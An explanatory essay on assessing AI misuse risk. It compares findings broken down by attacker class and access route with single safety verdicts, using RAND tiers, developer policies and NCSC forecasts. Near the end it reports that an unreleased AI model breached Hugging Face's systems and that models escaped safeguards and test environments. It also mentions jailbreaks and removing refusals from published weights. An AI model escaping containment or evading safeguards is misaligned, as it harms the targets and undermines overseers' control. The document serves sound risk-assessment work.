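# Reporting AI misuse risk by class of attacker or as a single safety verdict

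## What does a claim about AI misuse risk need to specify?

Misuse risk is the risk that a person or group deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, for instance by having it write code for an attack on a hospital's computers. Developers, governments and independent researchers try to assess this risk before a model is released. They report either a separate finding for each kind of attacker they worry about or one judgement on the whole model, such as "safe" or "high risk". The two kinds of report can be hard to reconcile, because a model that greatly improves one attacker's chances of success may hardly affect another's.

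Suppose a company releases Model M, which is good at finding software flaws and explaining how to exploit them. Three parties want to shut down a hospital's network. The first is a novice, a former patient with a grudge and no training in computing. The second is an expert who tests the security of company networks for a living. The third is a state team of forty specialists with a large budget and a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about.

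Whether Model M is safe depends on who the attacker is, what the target is, and how the attacker gets access to the model. Model M may give the novice most of the skill they lack. The expert already has the skill, so the model only saves them a few weeks of dull work. The state team could have shut the network down last year without any AI.

### The basic terms

Novices, trained experts and states are attacker classes, which group possible attackers by skill and resources. The former patient represents people who have a motive but no training. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body, defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its size. The attacker class matters because both depend partly on attackers' motives and resources. They also depend partly on society's defences, so nobody can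 determine either from the model alone.

An access route is the way an attacker reaches the model. The novice might use a public app, while the expert pays for a programming interface that lets software send requests to the model. Some developers open a model only to customers they have vetted. Others publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A state team might also steal weights that the developer meant to keep private.

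The access route largely determines whether safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and user vetting. For example, a filter in Model M's app might block any request for attack code. Once the weights are public, attackers can switch off external filters and train away the refusals, and the developer can neither see this happening nor recall the model (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Testing the filtered app therefore reveals little about the downloaded model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for publishing results both with and without safeguards because either set alone can mislead.

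The baseline is what an attacker could do without the model, using other available tools. For the novice, these include search engines, hacking forums and older AI models. Uplift is the improvement over the baseline that the model gives a particular attacker. For example, Model M gives the novice uplift if it reduces the study needed from a year to a week, but not if it only repeats the first page of search results.

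A claim about misuse risk needs a baseline for comparison. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens with pandemic potential and explain how to make them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, but it didn't compare the chatbot with Google or any other tool, so it could not show what the chatbot had added. Later studies that did measure uplift had less clear-cut results.

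Developers usually publish their findings in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and covers its abilities, tests and safeguards. Model M's card might give a headline verdict, a single word, grade or sentence that sums up the whole assessment, such as "Model M is safe for general release." Or it might give a tiered risk statement, with a separate finding for each attacker class and, ideally, each access route: "Model M gives novices little help attacking hospital networks through the app, but a great deal if they have the weights. It adds almost nothing for states on either route."

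Real claims sometimes come close to the tiered form. Zhang reports that in February 2026 the developer Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Both claims name an attacker, but the second does not specify how much help counts as meaningful. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that developers' thresholds rely on the words "meaningful", "material" and "significant" without clearly defining them.

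### What an attacker can do and what the model adds

People often confuse how much an attacker can do using the model with how much of that the model contributed. Some invented figures for the hospital attack illustrate the difference.

| Attacker | Chance of success without Model M | Chance of success with Model M | Gain in percentage points | Gain as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 times |
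| Expert | 30% | 48% | 18 | 1.6 times |
| State team | 95% | 96% | 1 | 1.01 times |

The state team is the most capable attacker with or without Model M, and gains the least from it. The expert gains the most when the increase is measured in percentage points, but the novice gains the most when it is measured as a multiple. A press release could truthfully describe the same person's gain as a sixfold increase or as an increase of five percentage points.

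An assessor has to address the number of attackers in each class and the damage their attacks would do, as well as their skill, because uplift per attacker doesn't determine where the extra harm will come from. If 500 novices, 20 experts and one state team each try once a year, Model M adds 25 successful attacks a year by novices, 3.6 by experts and 0.01 by the state team. A successful state attack would have to do 2,500 times as much damage as a novice's for the state team to add as much harm as the novices, which is conceivable for some kinds of attack.

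*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this calculation with estimated figures. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. It then compares a baseline of little or no AI use with use of the best AI systems of late 2025. Expected losses rise in seven of the nine cases, with the largest proportional rise in phishing by amateurs, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving up access or information. Expected losses fall in the other two cases, one of which is espionage by the most capable state groups.

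This is weaker evidence than it appears that the most skilled attackers gain least. Apart from phishing, Murray and colleagues found no clear relation between an attacker's skill and the gain. Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine cases, and language models simulating experts estimated the rest. The drop for state espionage arose partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder a skilled team, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. The team calls its results illustrative, and AI systems have become much better at hacking since. The results still give a reason not to assume that the gain steadily rises or falls with skill, from novice to state.

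A claim about uplift also needs to state its baseline and the baseline's date, because the baseline changes as new models are released. The U.S. AI Safety Institute counts existing AI models among the tools an attacker already has. If a rival publishes the weights of a system as good as Model M, Model M's uplift drops to almost nothing, but the novice remains just as dangerous as before. A series of models could add a lot of uplift in total even if each adds little to the one before.

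### Ladders and gates

In August 2026, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, offered a metaphor that helps explain why uplift varies so much. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a gate is the point beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker. The gate's height represents difficulty, not the severity of the harm. A ladder represents the resources and expertise the attacker uses to climb towards the gate.

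Nearly every attacker already has some of the resources that help with an attack, such as money, staff, laboratories, materials, legal authority or an existing audience. AI can add to these by supplying information, writing code, drawing up plans or working out why something failed, but it cannot supply everything an attacker lacks. A model may explain how to enrich uranium, but it does not provide centrifuges, and it may write large amounts of propaganda without providing an audience that trusts the source.

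This explains why the order in the hospital example is sometimes reversed. With nuclear weapons, a novice is unable to complete so many of the physical steps that even an excellent AI tutor changes nothing. A state with scientists, factories and a civilian nuclear industry may lack just the kind of knowledge a model can provide. In biology, Musheno describes work from 2026 in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and recovered 16 that worked. The AI provided a new capability, but only to people who already had specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and a well-run laboratory.

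The picture serves less well for an attacker who is through the gate already, like the state team outside the hospital. For such an attacker the model changes the pace or the number of attacks, or how easily they escape notice. Musheno allows for this in a list of six things that an evaluation should measure. Here they are, filled in for the novice and Model M:

1. The harmful outcome and the threshold for it: the hospital's network is down for at least a day.
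2. The attacker, and the part of the ladder already built: a laptop, some free time, no training.
3. The bottleneck that the model removes or weakens: finding a usable flaw in the hospital's software.
4. The resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required: a week of work in place of a year of study.
5. The human steps and physical constraints that remain: the novice must still get a first foothold, perhaps by deceiving a member of staff.
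6. Whether the same ability also helps the defence: the hospital could use Model M to find and repair the flaw first.

A claim also needs to specify how the attacker gets access to the model and the state of its safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to have testers play the attacker at each level of access, from a limited programming interface to full possession of the weights, to find the lowest level at which the attack works. It also advises them to consider testing with and without safeguards. Evaluators are asked to allow for the difference between their own effort and an attacker's, since a team that gave up after two days has not shown what a patient group could do in six months.

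### The dispute over verdicts

A claim that specifies all of this is long, and people disagree about whether it should end in a single judgement.

Some argue that a safety verdict cannot be interpreted unless it specifies an attacker. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that a question about safety has no meaning until someone specifies a context. In their phishing example, the email itself is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whoever asks for them. Part of their evidence is now dated. They played down the help models could give with biological weapons because the information was already online, but a year later companies could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful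 help. The argument about context does not depend on that example.

Zhang applies the same argument to the design of tests. A tester has to decide how many attempts at a task to allow the model, perhaps five or a hundred. A hundred is realistic only for an attacker with money and patience, so a tester who has no attacker in mind has no way to choose. Yet Zhang found that some of the safety policies of twelve leading developers, including those of Cohere and Nvidia, did not describe an attacker.

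The other camp holds that developers cannot act on a table of risks by attacker without an overall verdict. A developer either publishes Model M's weights or keeps them, and if it publishes, the novice and the state team download the same file, so it must make one decision for all attackers even though the risk from each differs. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, requires such a verdict. Signatories may express their estimates as a score or a matrix, but they must then determine whether the overall risk is acceptable, and they may go ahead only if it is. Cullen O'Keefe, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues more narrowly that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself and sometimes on its surroundings. This claim is about where to act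 rather than how to report, but anyone who acts on the model needs a judgement about it.

*The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), which covers AI product testing in general, asks reviewers to make only the narrowest claim their evidence supports. It also asks for a stated decision rule and a named person with the authority to accept the remaining uncertainty.

The disagreement is over who should weigh the classes of attacker against each other. If the assessors publish only a table of risk by class, a minister or an editor will combine the entries anyway, probably in a hurry and with less knowledge. But to combine them, the assessors must decide how many novice attackers matter as much as one state, and a hospital's head of security and a defence ministry have good reason to answer that differently.

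## How are attackers and their access to a model sorted into classes?

The labels "novice", "expert" and "state" are imprecise. A novice might have a weekend or a year to spend on an attack, and a state might assign forty people to one or a thousand. Researchers have tried to describe attackers more exactly, either by ranking them on a single scale or by rating them on several attributes separately.

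### One scale with five tiers

The best-known single scale comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to it in their safety policies, although RAND designed it to classify people who might steal a model rather than people who might misuse one. For its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five tiers of "operational capacity".

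| Tier | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
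| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and a state's legal cover |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public research | Several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

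The tiers classify operations rather than attackers. A skilled hacker who uses the same crude attack on thousands of targets counts as an amateur for that operation. A leading state can run more than 100 tier 4 operations a year but reserves tier 5 operations for a handful of priorities. A single table row for "states" therefore covers operations whose budgets differ by a factor of 100.

Each tier includes all the abilities of the tiers below it. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, since real attackers differ in money, skill, staff and access. But it lets a security manager assume that defences strong enough to stop a crime syndicate will also stop an amateur.

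RAND's tiering works less well for malicious employees. They may have little money and no hacking skill, yet RAND puts them in the same tier as crime syndicates. A follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that they share a tier because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defences only partly overlap. Grouping attackers this way makes sense for deciding how much to spend on security. But an assessor reporting misuse risk would want to group attackers by how much the model helps them, which may produce quite different groups.

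The scale also mostly measures skill at breaking into computers and organisations. A microbiologist with a laboratory and no computing skills would rank at or below the bottom, but could be much closer to making a biological weapon than a syndicate of ten hackers would be.

The upper two tiers are less certain than the lower three, because the experts RAND consulted agreed far less about what attackers in them could do. The budgets can also be misleading, because states reuse tools from earlier operations, so another attack costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer.

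### Six attributes in place of one scale

Zhang rates an attacker separately on six attributes. Technical sophistication is skill with AI models, and prior domain knowledge is expertise in the field where the harm would occur, such as microbiology. Organisational capacity covers the size and structure of the group. Operational infrastructure is the equipment and access the attacker already has, and financial capacity is what they could still buy. The last attribute is time. Infrastructure has four tiers, and the other attributes have five each.

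Zhang works through two examples. The first is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone and shares a university laboratory. The second is a group of five criminals who want money quickly and use attack tools that anyone can buy.

| Attribute | Range of tiers | Graduate researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | From typing prompts to redefining what AI can do | S2: runs and controls their own model | S3: builds tools and workflows around models |
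| Domain knowledge (P) | From none to intuitive mastery | P3: some specific expertise, can plan an approach | P2: knows the concepts, can follow a protocol |
| Organisation (C) | From one person to an institution of 100 or more | C1: alone | C2: small group with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure (I) | From public resources to large permanent facilities | I2: restricted or institutional access | I3: equipment that they own and control |
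| Money (F) | From under $1,000 to over $10 million | F1: under $1,000 | F3: $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time (T) | From under a day to over six months | T4: one to six months | T2: one day to one week |

In Zhang's notation, the researcher is [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4] and the group is [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. The tier numbers add up to 13 for the researcher and 15 for the group, out of a possible 29. An assessor could reasonably call both "moderately capable".

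But the researcher and the criminals need different things from a model. The researcher already knows the biology and may want help with planning and logistics over several months of solitary work. Zhang suggests testing for this by giving long planning tasks to participants with doctoral-level training. The criminals have money and tools but know little about their target, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model speeds up their research and fills gaps in their expertise. A quiz on technical knowledge would measure some of the risk from the criminals but very little of the risk from the researcher.

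Zhang based some of the tiers on records of real attacks. The money tiers run from the 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms, which cost at most about $75, to the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which cost about $69 million. The September 11 attacks fall between them, at roughly $900,000 in today's money. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000.

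The time tiers have a weaker basis. For physical attacks, Zhang used data on how long American terrorists spent preparing. For cyberattacks, the data are on how long intruders stayed inside a network before someone noticed them, with a median of 14 days in 2025. The two measures cover different phases of an attack, and Zhang treats both only as rough guides.

The scheme is hard to apply consistently, even in the worked examples. The researcher's code is S2, but Zhang says that the researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer apps, which fits S1 better. The criminals' code is S3, but Zhang describes their skill with AI as "intermediate", which is the label for S2. Their infrastructure code is I3, which is for attackers who own their infrastructure, but they rent theirs. Three of the twelve codes are therefore doubtful, and two assessors working separately would probably disagree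 more often than that.

The larger problem is the number of possible attackers. Five attributes with five tiers and one with four allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 12,500 combinations. With five access routes, a full table would have 62,500 cells. Many of these describe no real attacker. For example, an organisation of more than a hundred people is unlikely to have less than $1,000. But a readable table would still have to merge nearly all of the rest. Zhang's scheme is more useful for defining the few classes that remain. It allows ranges, so an assessor could define "novice" as P1 to P2 and F1 to F2, and readers would know which attackers the finding covers.

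### How developers describe attackers

Few developers give that much detail. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 21, 2026, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The most specific description of an attacker came from Magic, an AI start-up, which imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert" for weapons and "a moderately skilled actor" for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind wrote about "low to medium resourced actors", which describes their money but not their skill. Meta described both skill and group size with the phrase "small cells of low or moderate skill actors".

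Naver, Cohere and Nvidia described no attacker in either field, and Anthropic and xAI described none for cyberattacks. Zhang also points out that major developers of downloadable models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published such descriptions, although they cannot recall a model after release.

Developers also give different names to the same kind of attacker. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a "novice", while Microsoft gives a science or engineering education as its example of a "medium-skilled" attacker. A recent biology graduate could therefore be a novice in OpenAI's report and medium-skilled in Microsoft's, and a reader comparing the two might think they covered different people.

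Some of these policies have changed since Zhang's survey. Anthropic has issued three new versions of its policy, the latest effective July 8. In April, its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the attacker. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers instead to "a well-resourced team", which, according to a footnote, might mean a programme with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. A model meets the threshold if it lets such a team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is much easier to check than the earlier wording because it specifies both the attacker's resources and the help they lack.

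Google released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17, before Zhang finished the survey, but Zhang used version 3.0. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version still describes those who might gain weapons capability as low- to medium-resourced. It now recommends stronger protection against theft by insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

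Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, partly because a forthcoming model might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

### The non-expert threshold

Developers agree most about the novice attacker. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum compared its members' policies in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) and found slight variations on one capability threshold, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model reaches this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources.

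The members agreed less about the baseline. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. Amazon used whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time of testing. Two companies could therefore run the same test on the same novices and report different amounts of uplift. The Forum sees a case for a fixed year, which avoids a rising baseline, but worries that it will become too rigid.

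Because a novice would still need materials and a laboratory, the Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess further or add safeguards. Its members fully agreed only on the need to measure uplift for low-skilled attackers. Several also had thresholds for experts, but these varied more.

For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies two common thresholds. One is again significant help to people with limited expertise. The other is a model's ability to carry out a whole attack without human help, which does not depend on the attacker's skill. The policies generally have no threshold for skilled, well-funded groups such as state hacking teams. The Forum suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from AI tools but says they may be able to do the most harm. A table based on these policies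 would therefore have a well-defined row for novices but an almost empty one for states.

### Access routes, from most control to least

Developers have the most control over a model that only their own staff can use. When they give outsiders access, they have the most control over who uses the model if they vet each customer. They may then relax the safeguards for vetted customers, which reduces their control over what those customers can do. Anthropic (2026) describes a plan to check a partner's trustworthiness and intended use before adjusting the safeguards, so that a safety tester, for instance, could see what the model does without them.

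Almost anyone can sign up for a public app, but the developer runs the model and designs the interface, so it can filter requests, monitor conversations and close accounts. The developer can do the same with a programming interface, but an attacker has more freedom. The expert outside the hospital could write software that sends Model M thousands of requests and passes the answers to hacking tools that the developer cannot see.

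A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these powers, so its last chance to reduce the risk is before release.

When weights are stolen, the developer does not make that decision and may not know about the theft. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's internal design, but might be able to work it out from the weights. Stolen weights differ from published ones mainly because only the thief has them at first. If the developer has already published the weights, guarding its own copies is pointless, and a table doesn't need a separate entry for theft.

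A developer can also close some routes to a model and leave others open. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. A pause like this keeps new models out of the public app, where a novice would use them, but does not stop a state from trying to steal the weights.

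### Why attackers and routes have to be considered together

Not every attacker can use every route, and the attackers who would gain most from a model may be the least able to obtain a version without safeguards. Google DeepMind made this argument about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its 2025 policy, in a passage quoted by Zhang. The company expected low- to medium-resourced attackers to gain the most from a model, but thought they were unlikely to be as capable of stealing one as the groups in RAND's tier 3. A state may well be able to steal one. RAND identified eight methods of stealing weights that are probably beyond the three lower tiers but feasible for at least one of the upper two.

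Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose Model M without safeguards would raise a novice's chance of success by 20 percentage points and the state team's by 1 point. The novice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights, and the state team has a 1 in 5 chance. Multiplying the gain by the chance of theft gives an expected increase of 0.0002 points for the novice and 0.2 points for the state team. The state team's expected increase from theft is therefore 1,000 times the novice's, although the novice would gain 20 times as much from having the weights.

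Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it decided that one of its security standards did not need to cover sophisticated insiders. The standard was meant to address the threat of large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model's weights. A jailbreak can spread to thousands of users in a day, while only a few employees could steal the weights.

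The weak point in this argument is that a thief can share stolen weights. RAND cites press reports that a Meta model leaked online in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. If someone published Model M's stolen weights, the novice would no longer need to steal them, and their expected increase could rise from 0.0002 points to nearly 20.

Theft may also be easier for amateurs than RAND's tiers suggest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about stealing the know-how behind AI models, rather than the weights. The experts thought several methods were feasible even for the lowest tier, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems, because these methods depend on the defender's mistakes.

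Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the skills to use them. In Zhang's scheme, running a model on one's own equipment takes S2 skills, and altering its weights to remove refusals takes S4. The novice outside the hospital may have neither. But one person with S4 skills can remove the refusals and publish the altered model, and someone else can host it on a website for people who can only type prompts. An assessor who asks only whether a novice could modify Model M would miss this route.

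Anthropic's current policy roughly matches attackers to routes of access. For weapons that people with basic technical training might make, it recommends safeguards that are hard to jailbreak and precautions against opportunistic theft. For well-resourced teams that might develop new weapons, it recommends about the level of security that RAND considers necessary against tier 4 operations.

### Attackers who fit no class

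An employee of an AI company may be an expert in machine learning and a novice in biology, but their access makes them dangerous. Anthropic notes in its policy that staff may be able to use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public app. For its most capable future models, it recommends controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive. The simplest solution is to treat internal access as a sixth route, open to attackers with any level of skill. An insider at the target, such as a hospital technician who already has the network passwords, needs less help from Model M, so their baseline changes but their route to the model does not.

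A novice who hires an expert is hard to classify in any scheme based on personal skill. Under RAND's tiers, the operation would count as professional because a professional is working on it. Zhang's scheme would record the novice's lack of knowledge and their money separately. The choice of description matters because a rich novice's baseline includes the people they could hire. Model M might still help, since it costs less than an expert, who might also refuse the job or call the police. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is based on a similar comparison between using the model and recruiting a specialist.

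Some criminals use AI to make tools and sell them to others. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that relatively unsophisticated criminals have used AI to develop and sell ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The buyers may never use an AI model themselves. A test of novices using Model M would miss them, and a test of experts might find that the model saves the seller only a few weeks. If the seller has 200 customers, that saving could lead to 200 extra attacks. *Threat Models* (2024), a matrix from the AI security company Irregular, lists tool creation for third parties as a separate kind of uplift for each class of attacker from the technical non-expert upwards. An assessor could also count the seller's customers when estimating the number of attacks. Once the tools are on sale, they become part of every novice's baseline when the next model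 is assessed.

AI agents that can carry out an attack with little human help make the attacker's own skill less important. If the former patient could tell Model M to shut down the hospital's network and leave it to work, they might do as well as an expert giving the same instruction. Money would still matter, since research by the UK government's AI Security Institute, cited by Zhang, found that AI systems succeed more often at hacking tasks when they have a larger computing budget. If an agent is capable enough, sorting attackers by how much computing they can afford could make more sense than sorting them by skill.

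There may also be no human attacker. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which was one of the events behind OpenAI's rewrite. Axios places the breach among recent incidents in which models escaped their safeguards and test environments. Irregular's matrix has a row for the AI model alongside the rows for human attackers. But harm that nobody intended is not misuse, and Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

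## What does a risk statement broken down by attacker look like?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a fairly complete example in January 2024. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast how AI would change cyberattacks over the following two years. Its table gives a finding for each of three groups of attackers at each of five stages of an attack.

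The first stage, reconnaissance, is research on the target. Social engineering is tricking people into giving up access, for instance with a phishing email. The third stage covers the attacker's tools, such as malicious software and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Lateral movement is spreading from the first compromised computer to others on the same network, and exfiltration is copying data out.

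| Stage | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised cybercrime groups | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Social engineering, including phishing and passwords | Significant uplift (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Tools, such as malware and exploits | Moderate uplift (from low base) | Minimal uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
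| Lateral movement | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The original lists the three groups in the opposite order. It also has rows for each group's intent and existing capability, and a last row on what the findings imply.

### Reading the cells

The former patient from the hospital example belongs in the first of the three groups. For that group, "significant uplift (from low base)" is a forecast that AI would greatly improve an unskilled attacker's poor phishing between January 2024 and January 2026. NCSC expected this because AI can write convincing messages without the spelling, grammar and translation mistakes that often give phishing away. Because the novice starts from a low base, they may still be well behind a state team after improving.

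Two rows further down, the same attacker gets "no uplift" in lateral movement. NCSC expected this stage to keep depending on human expertise. So the former patient might get into a receptionist's email account with AI's help, but AI would not help them reach the computers that run the wards. A hospital's head of security could use that finding, but a single grade for the whole attack would hide it.

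By the table's ranking of sizes, the less-skilled group gains more than the other two in reconnaissance and social engineering, the same in exfiltration, and less in lateral movement. The last row, on implications, describes highly capable states as best placed to use AI in advanced operations. This is consistent with the uplift ratings for the five stages, because the last row describes ability rather than uplift.

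### Faults in the 2024 table

The ranking is confusing because the key under the table orders the labels as minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift, so "uplift" on its own means more than "moderate uplift". A reader who skips the key would probably take the bare word, which appears in six of the fifteen cells, to mean an unspecified amount. In the reconnaissance row, a reader needs the key to see that novices gain more than states.

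NCSC doesn't follow the key in its own text. It forecasts "moderate capability uplift" in social engineering, reconnaissance and exfiltration for the less advanced states and most companies that sell to states. The table gives that group "moderate uplift" only for reconnaissance, and the higher grade for social engineering and exfiltration.

The key doesn't include "No uplift", so a reader can't tell whether NCSC had evidence that AI made no difference or just had no evidence that it made one.

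The cell for highly capable states and their tools gives a likelihood, while the other fourteen give the size of the uplift. "Realistic possibility" is a set term on the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use. According to the text, AI could generate malware that gets past security filters, but only after training on good examples, and some states may have large enough collections. The cell doesn't state how much those states would gain. They might gain more than the novices in the same row if "uplift" has the meaning given in the key, but if it just means "some uplift", readers can't tell which group would gain more.

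More seriously, the tools row seems to conflict with the text. According to the text, it was "highly likely" that any uplift in developing malware and exploits would go only to attackers who were already capable. But the table gives those attackers only minimal uplift or a possibility of uplift, while it gives novices moderate uplift. NCSC may have been thinking of tools that novices buy, since it expected skilled groups to sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. In that case, the cell combines the help novices get from using AI themselves with the help their suppliers get from it, and the two call for different defences.

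The table also doesn't list access routes. The text mentions two. Attackers could use publicly available models, which it describes as good enough for targeted phishing, or train a private model on stockpiled malware. A developer's filters can affect only the first route. This omission matters less in a forecast about AI in general than it would in a report on one model, because an attacker refused by one product can try another. But readers still can't tell which of the fifteen findings would change if every public chatbot had better safeguards.

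The table doesn't include the evidence or the assessors' confidence for any cell. NCSC drew partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders could not have checked much of the evidence even if it had been included. NCSC did state that the whole table assumes no major breakthrough in AI during the two years.

### What came after the table

In May 2025 the agency published a successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which has no such table and discusses attackers in prose. It says only highly capable states will be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, because they have the money, training data and expertise. Most other groups will use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Skilled criminals will try to get around the safeguards on existing models and sell the resulting tools as a service, which will "uplift (from a low base)" novice criminals, hackers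 for hire and hacktivists.

The 2025 prose improves on the 2024 table by linking attackers to access routes. States can build their own systems, skilled criminals defeat the safeguards on other people's, and novices buy the results. But the prose no longer gives the size of each gain. The table rated novices' gain in phishing "significant" and their gain in tools "moderate", while the prose lists one ungraded "uplift" for opportunistic information gathering and disruption. Readers therefore can't tell from the two documents whether novices were expected to gain more or less than before.

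NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, from autumn 2026, extends the forecasts to 2028. The agency's annual review, published on November 3, also looks ahead to 2028, and several of its findings name countries instead of levels of skill. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, quotes the judgement that China, Russia and other states will "highly likely" use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028. The agency's review identifies China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and describes AI as a "force multiplier" for skilled attackers.

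Other statements from 2026 do not distinguish between classes of attacker. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, opens with a summary stating that AI increases the speed, scale and efficiency of "hostile actors". The finding that made headlines, for example in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), was that a ransomware attack by an unspecified attacker using AI-powered malware was highly likely by 2028. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, also referred only to "attackers" when he summarised its latest forecast, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*.

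A finding that names China is more useful to a defence ministry than one that refers to "highly capable states". But the finding about routine use is about how regularly attackers use AI, while the 2024 table estimated how much AI would help them. A state team could use Model M every working day and raise its chance of shutting down the hospital only from 95% to 96%. These findings therefore can't be used to update the 2024 table, even where they cover the same attackers.

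The forecasts also become outdated quickly. In May 2025, NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. In December 2026, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, addressed to all organisations.

### A matrix that names harms

The 2024 matrix from Irregular is also a table, but its cells describe what an attacker might do with AI's help and give no sizes. It has five rows for human attackers, from people with no technical background up to nation states, and a row for an AI model acting alone. Its three columns are kinds of improvement: more expertise, larger scale, and making tools for others.

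In the expertise column, a technical non-expert becomes able to run an attack from beginning to end. A specialist, such as a cybercrime group, can take on well-defended targets. A cybersecurity expert can run an advanced persistent threat (APT), a long, hidden intrusion usually associated with states. Roughly speaking, the model raises each of these attackers to the level above. States are already at the top, so their cell lists new kinds of attack.

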